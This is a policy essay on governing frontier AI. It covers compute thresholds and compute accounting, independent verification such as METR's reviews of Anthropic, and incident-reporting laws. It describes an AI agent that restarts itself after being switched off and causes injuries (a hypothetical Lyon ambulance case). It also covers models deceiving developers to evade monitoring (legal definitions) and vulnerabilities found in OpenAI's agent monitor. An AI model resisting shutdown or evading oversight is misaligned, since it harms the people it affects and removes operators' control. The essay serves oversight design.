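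Training compute was a good place to start because, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pretraining had fairly predictable results and required scarce chips and energy, so regulators could tell roughly who was about to build something powerful. Caputo also reports signs that returns from pretraining were diminishing, though some researchers disputed this even then. Even if larger training runs still help, there is a case against relying on training compute alone, because it does not show what a model can do with more time.

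### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose lawmakers choose a line because a model currently needs about that much training to acquire a dangerous ability. If better methods reduce the required computing by a factor g each year, after t years the model needs only 1/g^t of the original amount. A fixed line is then too high by a factor of g^t. The table gives this factor for three illustrative values of g:

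| g | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |

A regulator could estimate g by choosing a test and a passing score, then finding the smallest training run that reaches that score each year. If that run took 8 × 10^24 operations one year and 2 × 10^24 the next, g would be 4. The estimate would depend on the test and on how long the model may run on each question. A single g for all of AI would therefore be misleading, and a law that fixed one in advance could go out of date.

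A line can also become too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months over 13 years, or about fourfold per year. This is growth in how much computing developers use, so it is different from g. If it continues, a line meant to pick out only the leading models will be too low by a factor of about 64 after three years.

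Whether lawmakers would have to raise or lower a computing-power threshold over time depends on its function. They would have to keep raising it to target models at the cutting edge, which Toner and Fist consider more feasible than targeting models above a given level of risk. To catch every model with a given dangerous ability, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold.

The EU AI Act contains both ideas. It requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. But it also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve.

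There is now pressure to raise the threshold, or at least to stop it from covering so many models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

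Raising the line would save regulators' time but miss more models like DeepSeek-V3. Lowering it quickly becomes impractical. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, with 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. If g were 3, a line lowered for five years to track the same ability would end at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $570,000. Many companies and universities could afford that. A drafter should at least state which of the two purposes a line serves, so that whoever updates it knows which way to move it.

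### A record that outlasts the threshold

The threshold will need to change often, but AI developers would not have to change how they keep records each time, just as a bank keeps the same books when its regulator changes the capital requirement. Developers could keep a detailed account of their computing, and lawmakers could decide which entries count toward the threshold. This proposal adapts to computing an idea from Merton and Bodie, that accounts should record risk as well as value.

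Here is what the record might contain for the example model, with invented figures for everything except pretraining and serving:

| Entry | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, including generating the attempts | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Work lost in crashes | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Training reward models | 0.2 × 10^24 |
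| Serving customers | 200 × 10^24 |

Pretraining alone falls below the EU threshold. Adding reinforcement learning and synthetic data, as the Commission's guidelines would, raises the total above it, to 1.1 × 10^25. All development work totals 1.16 × 10^25, and including service to customers raises that to 2.1 × 10^26. If the developer kept only one total, nobody could recalculate it after the definition changed. Separate entries would let a regulator apply a new rule to old models and estimate how many companies it would cover before adopting the rule.

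The record should also show which other models supplied data or parameters, and how much of the company's computing went to AI systems doing research. These entries would help in assessing distilled models and models designed by other models, even if the law never counted them toward a computing total.

A bank's risk accounts show how much it would gain or lose if interest rates changed. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would show how a model's scores on a fixed set of tests change when it gets ten or a hundred times as much computing power for each task. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power might have very different results, just as two banks with identical balance sheets can have different exposures. The tests would need replacing as models mastered them, so these results would go out of date sooner than the FLOP entries.

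Keeping a detailed record costs money, and a leak would reveal trade secrets. A reasonable compromise is for developers to keep the full record themselves, send regulators a summary, and produce the details on request.

### Who should keep the record

Developers, cloud providers and chip makers could all keep part of it. The Commission's guidelines give a formula that helps to compare them:

Training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

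Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could theoretically perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice.

| | Developer | Cloud provider | Chip maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Knows | Knows what each customer rents | Knows how many it sold |
| Time | Knows | Knows | Does not know |
| Peak speed | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Utilisation | Knows | May be able to estimate | Does not know |
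| Purpose of the work | Knows | Relies largely on the customer | Does not know |
| Main weakness | Gains from a low figure | Misses developers' own data centres | Loses track after resale |

Of the three, only the developer can fill in the whole record, but it has the strongest reason to understate the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to confirm them.

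A cloud provider's bills are a useful second source, but they rarely show whether a customer close to a threshold has crossed it. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. At 35% utilisation the total would be 9.1 × 10^24, below the EU threshold of 10^25, and at 40% it would be 1.04 × 10^25, above it. The bill would still be enough to catch a customer who reported only a tenth of the computing it used.

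Toner and Fist suggest that cloud providers identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power and have them state how they plan to use it. They warn that heavy requirements could drive developers towards scattered or less advanced chips that are harder to oversee, so these duties should stay light. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, in which case no single provider would see the total.

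Chip makers know the least detail, but their sales figures show the most computing power a group of companies could have. If the developers in a country reported using half of the chips sold there, a regulator would know to ask about the other half. The best arrangement is probably for developers to keep the main record, for cloud providers to record chip-hours separately, and for chip makers to supply sales figures as a rough check.

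### Whether compute accounting is a function

Compute accounting is the most doubtful entry in the earlier list of functions. It passes two of the three tests, since powerful AI could escape notice if nobody tracked who was building it, and different bodies could keep the record. But it fails the other, which is whether the task would survive a change in technology. If someone found a way to train leading models with a hundredth of the computing, the record would still be accurate but would no longer show where the most capable models were.

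The function is to know who has powerful AI and who is about to get it. It passes all three tests, so a drafter should put it on the list and treat compute accounting as one of the tools for performing it. Merton and Bodie classify accounting similarly, as part of the financial infrastructure, along with legal procedures and trading facilities, rather than as one of their six financial functions.

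Measuring training compute is a tool, but a necessary one, as risk accounting was for Merton and Bodie. Developers have to plan their training compute in advance, so regulators can learn about a large training run months before there is a finished model to test, which is an advantage over most other evidence. The tool works best as an early warning, combined with tests of finished models and, as Caputo recommends, with monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms. Spending, the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, can also give an early warning, but it is less informative about any particular model.

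Computing power also limits how much AI anyone can run, however the models were made. At the useful speed in the earlier price example, 10,000 chips can perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The example model needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips could process 20 million tokens a second. If an AI agent needs 50 tokens a second, they could run 400,000 agents at once, though probably fewer in practice because chips often work less efficiently when generating text. Even if training compute stopped predicting ability altogether, a regulator would still need a record of computing power to know whether a company could run a hundred such agents or hundreds of thousands.

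## Checking what developers say about their systems

Outsiders have to take a developer's word for its computing figures, and also for how dangerous a model is, how well the model's safeguards work and how much of the company's research AI now does. Someone other than the developer has to check these claims.

A drafter can specify verification by its result: someone independent and competent, with enough access, can establish whether a claim is true, publish the finding and trigger a consequence. This wording partly adapts Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. The consequence comes from ARI's plan, in which the government can act on what examiners find. An arrangement can meet most of these conditions but fail one, so it helps to know what each failure looks like.

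### Signs that a condition is missing

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that most of what AI companies say about losing control of their systems is too vague to be false, so nobody can verify it. "This model gives a beginner no more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does" is much easier to audit than "We have appropriate safeguards." Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should spend their time producing new evidence instead of certifying the claims companies now make. A rule requiring developers to make specific claims on listed subjects could support both kinds of work.

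**Independence.** Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Conflicts over money are easier to deal with than those over jobs and future access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its recent work at Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens for using Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its later access to companies. A verifier that discloses no conflicts and has never publicly disagreed with a company deserves some suspicion.

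**Competence.** In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people answer such questions unreliably. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who only confirmed that the survey had taken place would have passed the report. An incompetent auditor is therefore likely to repeat the company's figures without recalculating them. Incompetence is easier to detect if a second team can repeat the tests, which Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face considers important alongside access and expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six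 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against published science. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that they cannot do this with the most advanced AI models, because trade secrets and confidentiality agreements hide how companies build them. A verifier without enough access ends up reviewing documents that the company wrote about itself.

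**Publication.** A finding can reach the government, the public or both. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry in 2023, in which developers would tell the government in confidence about each advanced model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists who do not profit from faster progress could join the discussion, and outsiders could judge how good the evaluators are. Publication fails completely when nobody outside the company hears of the finding, and partly when the public gets a verdict without the evidence for it.

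The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting production, but METR had not verified this, so outsiders again had only the company's word. Hadfield's registry would have more force, because commercial customers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. The government could therefore quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

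### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of voluntary access because the company invited the scrutiny and improved the terms over the year. The terms were poor at first. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff employee-like access. It could no longer veto their reports but could still require redactions.

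In the largest study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

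Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
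| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace exactly doubled, AI by itself would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and the link to messier work is uncertain.

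Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR on one of the most important findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

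Anthropic also narrowed the study while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. If a law required the record of computing use proposed earlier, this division would be one of the entries a verifier would most want to examine.

### What METR disputed

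Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. This commitment is much easier to check than is usual in the industry.

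In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

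METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but disagrees about the warning threshold, which METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed.

A verifier asked only whether Anthropic's public statement was true might have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the public version left out how close the number was to 2 and how uncertain the company was about it. A rule on verification should therefore require verifiers to check both whether a claim is true and whether it would mislead a reasonable reader. METR could check the second only because it had both versions of the report.

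In early November, Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its report on 5 November, and a day later Cotra judged from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR's report caused the change. Securities law may have mattered too, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings.

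The redactions also led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redacted material on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the unredacted report, because the redacted material could help other developers speed up. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

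Byrne's argument is convincing on this point. Publishing a more efficient training method could accelerate Anthropic's competitors, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Showing the method to a few cleared officials is much less risky, though it could still leak. Those officials could also judge, independently of Anthropic, whether each redaction was necessary.

Voluntary access worked well for establishing whether a claim was true, since METR found a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found from the public report. It worked less well for publication, as the conclusions came out without most of the evidence. No consequence followed automatically, and nobody outside Anthropic could insist that it restore the check it had dropped. This was also a favourable case, because a company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone.

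There is still a reasonable case for voluntary access. Inspectors with a legal right of entry might have to go through lawyers and receive only what the statute lists, whereas METR, with voluntary access, interviewed researchers and read internal estimates. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but companies can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

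### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

The same conditions apply to any other arrangement. The table compares the main ones in use or under discussion. "Probably" marks an inference from how an arrangement is set up.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the verifier | What the public may not see | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government testers | Taxpayers | The government | Whatever the government withholds | The government, or a company that stops submitting models |
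| METR at Anthropic | METR, apart from free tokens | Anthropic | Non-public information that Anthropic redacts | Probably either side |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Probably varies; OpenAI has given METR tokens | OpenAI | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts | Probably either side |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Probably trade secrets | The legislature |
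| Licensed private bodies | Probably the developer | The developer, from those the government authorises | Probably depends on the licence | The developer, by opting out, and probably the government, by withdrawing a licence |
| ARI, phase one | Taxpayers | The government | Filings on automated research, except in aggregate | Congress |
| ARI, phases two and three | Taxpayers for government work, probably developers for the rest | Partly the developer, partly the government | The same | Congress |

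Government testers are the least dependent on the companies, but they depend on politicians. Staff at the American testing office report to the White House, and the office has stopped publishing its research. The British office relies on companies to submit their models.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar to Anthropic's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With four assessors, OpenAI would still have some outside scrutiny if one lost access after criticising it. However, the agreed scopes may exclude whatever OpenAI would rather not discuss, and a question that none of them covers could go unexamined. METR works inside both companies, which suggests that few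 organisations have enough expertise. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

Illinois has made audits mandatory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes its law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer cannot stop the audits after an unwelcome result, but if it can choose its auditor, it could hire a more agreeable one the following year. A year is also a long time between audits in this industry. METR's main estimate is that, in the year before the study ended, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken about two years at the earlier pace.

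In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise several private oversight bodies and let developers opt in to oversight by one of them. As an incentive, a developer that met a heightened standard of care would gain some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Hadfield's "regulatory markets" similarly aim to attract private investment into better methods of regulation.

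These proposals would bring to oversight some of the competition that Merton and Bodie relied on in finance. But the customers would be the developers, who may prefer a cheap and lenient verifier to a good one. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous. Ball includes safeguards against verifiers competing by lowering their standards, but the government would still need enough expertise to notice when a verifier had become lenient. That takes some of the same expertise as examining developers directly.

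ARI would build that expertise first. Its plan has three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet.
2. For each area of risk, the government and one accredited private verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the private one.
3. The developer chooses one accredited verifier for each area, and the government assigns another.

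Work would move to private verifiers only in areas where a designated official certifies, against fixed criteria, that accredited verifiers have enough capacity. If the market never develops, the plan stays in phase one. In the third phase, a developer that chose a lenient verifier would also be checked by one it did not choose, and the government would settle disagreements between the two verifiers.

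ARI expects a shortage of staff to limit the government before a lack of competence does. Its plan covers five areas of risk, so in the second phase six developers would need 60 examinations per cycle, half of them by the government. Twenty developers would need 200. The developer counts are only illustrative, but they show why even a government with excellent examiners might want private help.

Some examiners would test models, and others would inspect the company's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Examiners can find through testing that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, or through inspection that the company never ran the tests it promised. Incident reports and whistleblowers could also prompt unscheduled examinations.

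### Following a framework and having a good one

ARI's term for following a published safety framework is compliance, and its term for the framework meeting the federal minimum is adequacy.

A company's framework might commit it to giving each new model a multiple-choice biology quiz and adding safeguards if the model scores above 90%. If a model scores 85% and the company releases it without safeguards, the company has complied fully. But the quiz might not show whether the model can guide someone through laboratory work, in which case the framework is inadequate even though the company followed it. A framework can also be too easy to comply with, as when a company promises only to "consider" pausing development.

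ARI reserves judgments of adequacy for the government because they shape the next set of standards, whereas checking compliance only means comparing the company's conduct with a fixed text. Ball's proposal comes closer to delegating both, since the private bodies could compete over technical standards as well as ways of checking compliance with them.

Recent experience gives Ball some support. METR, a private organisation, reviewed the February risk report and found that its evidence was not good enough to support its conclusion. This was a judgment of adequacy, though of one report's evidence rather than a whole framework. Few government offices could have done it better. If private experts can make such judgments well, a rule that excludes them would waste scarce expertise.

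But judging whether a framework is adequate involves estimating how likely it is to prevent a given harm and deciding how much of the remaining risk the public should have to accept. Experts can make the estimate, and a drafter can delegate it to anyone with the necessary skill. Deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice about other people's safety, so someone whom voters can remove should make it. A private body also has a conflict of interest in making that choice if its income depends on developers choosing it. A drafter should therefore let private verifiers recommend a judgment on adequacy but leave the decision to a public authority.

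That authority may make worse decisions than the experts who advise it would. An administration that wants faster development could accept weak frameworks, and one that dislikes a particular company could reject a good one. It would help to publish the experts' recommendation and require the authority to give written reasons for departing from it, so that courts and legislators could see the disagreement. A determined government could still override the experts, but this would be harder to hide than if the government did all the analysis itself.

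Another difficulty is that some of the risks are poorly understood. Cotra describes the science of loss of control as nascent and says there are no settled methods for measuring it. ARI proposes that developers halt further development or deployment while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. With so little agreement in the field, this could stop work often and would give a single dissenting expert a great deal of power. For these risks, a regulator could first require developers to produce and disclose specific evidence, then set a pass mark once there is enough evidence to justify one.

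### Naming the result in the rule

A law that names the best current test can go out of date, though lawmakers may be tempted to write one because a named test is easy to understand and enforce. For example, Anthropic's models are increasingly reaching the top of the benchmarks behind METR's estimate, which leaves little room to measure further progress. If a law required a particular benchmark, companies would have to keep reporting scores after they stopped being informative, and the law would be out of date by the four questions used earlier.

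Naming the result also has drawbacks, because developers would know less about what to expect and a lenient verifier could pick a lenient test. ARI partly addresses this by requiring each framework to explain how the developer evaluates a risk and why its techniques are sufficient. A rule could require verifiers to do the same and to say how they might be wrong. METR did this voluntarily, listing reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than its estimate. The regulator could publish a list of acceptable tests as guidance and replace them as they stop being useful, without changing the legal duty.

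A clause along these lines might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and does not come from any existing law or proposal.

> At least twice a year, a large developer must have its published claims about serious risks examined by someone independent of it who has the necessary skill and access. The examiner must determine whether each claim is true and not misleading, publish the findings, methods and reasons, and give the oversight body anything withheld from the published version. If a claim is false or misleading, the oversight body must, within 30 days, order a correction, restrict the system, or publish its reasons for doing neither.

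The clause does not name an agency, a benchmark or a kind of verifier. METR, an Illinois auditor or a federal examiner could do the work if they met the conditions. The clause also gives the oversight body what Byrne asked for, without requiring the developer to publish its trade secrets.

The clause's weakest words are "necessary skill and access". A developer would read them narrowly and an examiner broadly, and a court might take longer to settle the dispute than the model stays in use. A drafter could let the oversight body settle such disputes within days, and have the examiner publish a list of everything it asked for and did not receive. The clause also covers only what a developer has chosen to claim, so it has to be paired with a duty to make claims on the subjects that matter, or companies would be safest saying less.

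## Reporting incidents to those who can act

An examiner sees an AI system only occasionally, and some failures appear only once many people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system for reporting harm after release, and suggests that existing regulators could act on the reports, perhaps without new powers specific to AI.

The function is to pass news of harm, or of a near miss, to someone who can act on it in time. To turn this into a rule, a drafter has to decide five things:

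1. What counts as an incident or a near miss.
2. Who is likely to learn of it first, and so should report it.
3. How long they have.
4. Who receives the report.
5. How the lessons get back to everyone else.

This breakdown is an adaptation of the functional approach and not a published method.

### The options for each choice

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the OECD calls an event in which AI causes harm an incident, and one in which it could have caused harm a hazard. A rule that covers only actual harm produces fewer reports and makes it easier for companies to tell when one is due, but problems need not be reported until someone is hurt. Reports of near misses give earlier warning, but near misses are much harder to define for a system that constantly makes small mistakes. A drafter could require reports of serious harm and of a few kinds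 of near miss that are dangerous and easy to recognise, such as the theft of a model's weights, and leave the rest voluntary.

There are few developers, and they understand their models best, so requiring them to report incidents produces a small number of well-informed reports. But the business running a system usually sees the damage first. The company hosting it may notice strange activity without knowing what it means, and the victims may not know that AI was involved at all. Requiring a report from whoever learns of the harm would miss fewer incidents, but it would also bring more reports from people who can't explain what happened.

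Short deadlines let someone intervene while the danger continues, and long ones give the company time to find the cause. Staged reports avoid most of this conflict. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. When the deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. If it starts when a company confirms an incident, the company can gain time by investigating slowly. Starting it when the company has a reasonable suspicion removes some of that advantage, though a company that doesn't monitor for incidents may never suspect one.

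A regulator can order a company to fix a problem, which is a good reason to send it incident reports but also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. A neutral body would probably be told more but could do less about it. For some incidents, the person best able to act is a police officer, or an engineer at the developer who can change the model the same day.

Keeping incident reports confidential protects trade secrets and stops attackers from copying a method that worked. But it also leaves other companies to repeat the same mistakes. Yearly statistics are safe to publish but arrive too late to prevent much. Prompt warnings with the names removed are more useful, and the body that receives the reports can hold back technical details until developers have fixed the fault.

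### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which for these laws means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident;
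- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be a near miss. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state. California's law uses a wider definition in its whistleblower chapter, where damage to property is enough.

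The EU Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims.

| | Who must report | When the clock starts | Time limit | Recipient |
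| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | The frontier developer | It discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The frontier developer | It determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider of the system | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
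| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider of the model | It learns that its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

In both states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. The start-up in the earlier comparison, which was well funded but had no revenue, would have to report, but apparently could not be fined under these laws if it didn't.

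For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report as soon as they establish that a causal link is reasonably likely, with 15 days as the outer limit. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

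artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says that providers' reporting duty began on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, so the duty probably has nothing to apply to until then. Orrick adds that systems already on the market by December 2027 will be subject to the requirements for listed uses only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

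The voluntary code of practice sets the detailed reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them as 2 days for harm to infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code thus covers theft of weights, which the American laws do not.

### An ambulance agent that restarts itself

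A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. A developer sells access to a frontier model and has signed the EU code. A second company, the operator, builds an agent on the model and uses it to dispatch ambulances in Lyon, which is a high-risk use under the EU Act. A third company hosts the agent. The operator launched the agent in January 2028, so the EU's high-risk rules apply. No other EU reporting law covers the operator.

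On 1 March 2028 (day 0), staff switch the agent off for maintenance. It restarts itself and keeps assigning ambulances for six hours. Two patients suffer permanent injuries because help comes late. The operator notices on 3 March (day 2), when someone reads the logs, and tells the developer on 5 March (day 4).

| Company | Rule | Must report to | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | EU, high-risk systems | French market surveillance authority | 18 March |
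| Operator | California and New York | Nobody | None |
| Developer | New York | Department of Financial Services | 8 March |
| Developer | California | Office of Emergency Services | 20 March |
| Developer | EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | 20 March |
| Host | All four | Nobody | None |

The developer must report the accident in France to two American states because their definitions depend on the model, not on where the harm occurs. The New York State Senate's text requires only that the model have some connection to the state. If the agent were still running in other cities and patients were in imminent danger, the developer would also have to alert a suitable authority by 6 March. If one of the patients had died, the operator's deadline would be 13 March and the developer's deadline under the code would be 15 March.

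The reports also differ in content. California's form has four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An initial report under the EU code also covers the victims, the chain of events, the evidence and the response. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, adds a root cause analysis. If the companies fixed the problem on 1 April, the developer would have until 31 May.

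Several of these reports depend on doubtful readings of the rules. Neither state defines "loss of control", so the developer might argue that a faulty restart was an ordinary bug, or that traffic caused the injuries. Two injured patients are far below the threshold of 50, so if the restart was a bug, neither state would receive a report. If the agent had instead destroyed $50 million of equipment and hurt nobody, the EU rules would still require a report, but the American laws would require one only if the model had also deceived its developer.

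The developer's reports also depend on the operator telling it about the incident, which none of these provisions requires, though a contract might. A deployer must inform the system's provider, but here the operator is both deployer and provider. If the operator had bought the agent from a fourth company, it would have had to tell that company by 4 March under the draft guidance, and that company would have become responsible for the report to the French authority.

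### The same accident with an open-weight model

Now suppose the developer had published the model's weights, the operator had downloaded them, and nobody contacted the developer. The developer still has a legal duty to report in California and New York, but it never discovers the incident or has grounds to suspect one, so neither state's reporting deadline starts to run. The host still has no duty to report.

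The EU code does slightly better. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must monitor outside sources, including news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. A newspaper story about the ambulances might reach the developer if it named the model. A developer that had not signed the code would still have a general duty under the Act to track serious incidents if its model counted as posing systemic risk.

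Only the operator's report, due by 18 March, remains unchanged. The French authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, by 25 March at the latest, and notify the European Commission immediately. But Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn the developer or the other businesses that run the same model. If the operator had used the agent for something outside the EU's high-risk list, such as scheduling deliveries, nobody would have had to report the incident.

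A functional rule would require anyone who develops, runs or hosts an AI system to report a serious incident once they learn of it, and would require whoever receives the report to tell the developer and other known users. One report would satisfy the duty for everyone involved. Many small operators would not know whether the model was at fault, so their first notice should only have to state what happened and which system they were using. Hosts should have to report what they learn in running their service, but not to search their customers' data for incidents, which would harm privacy more than it would improve reporting.

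### Aviation's confidential reports

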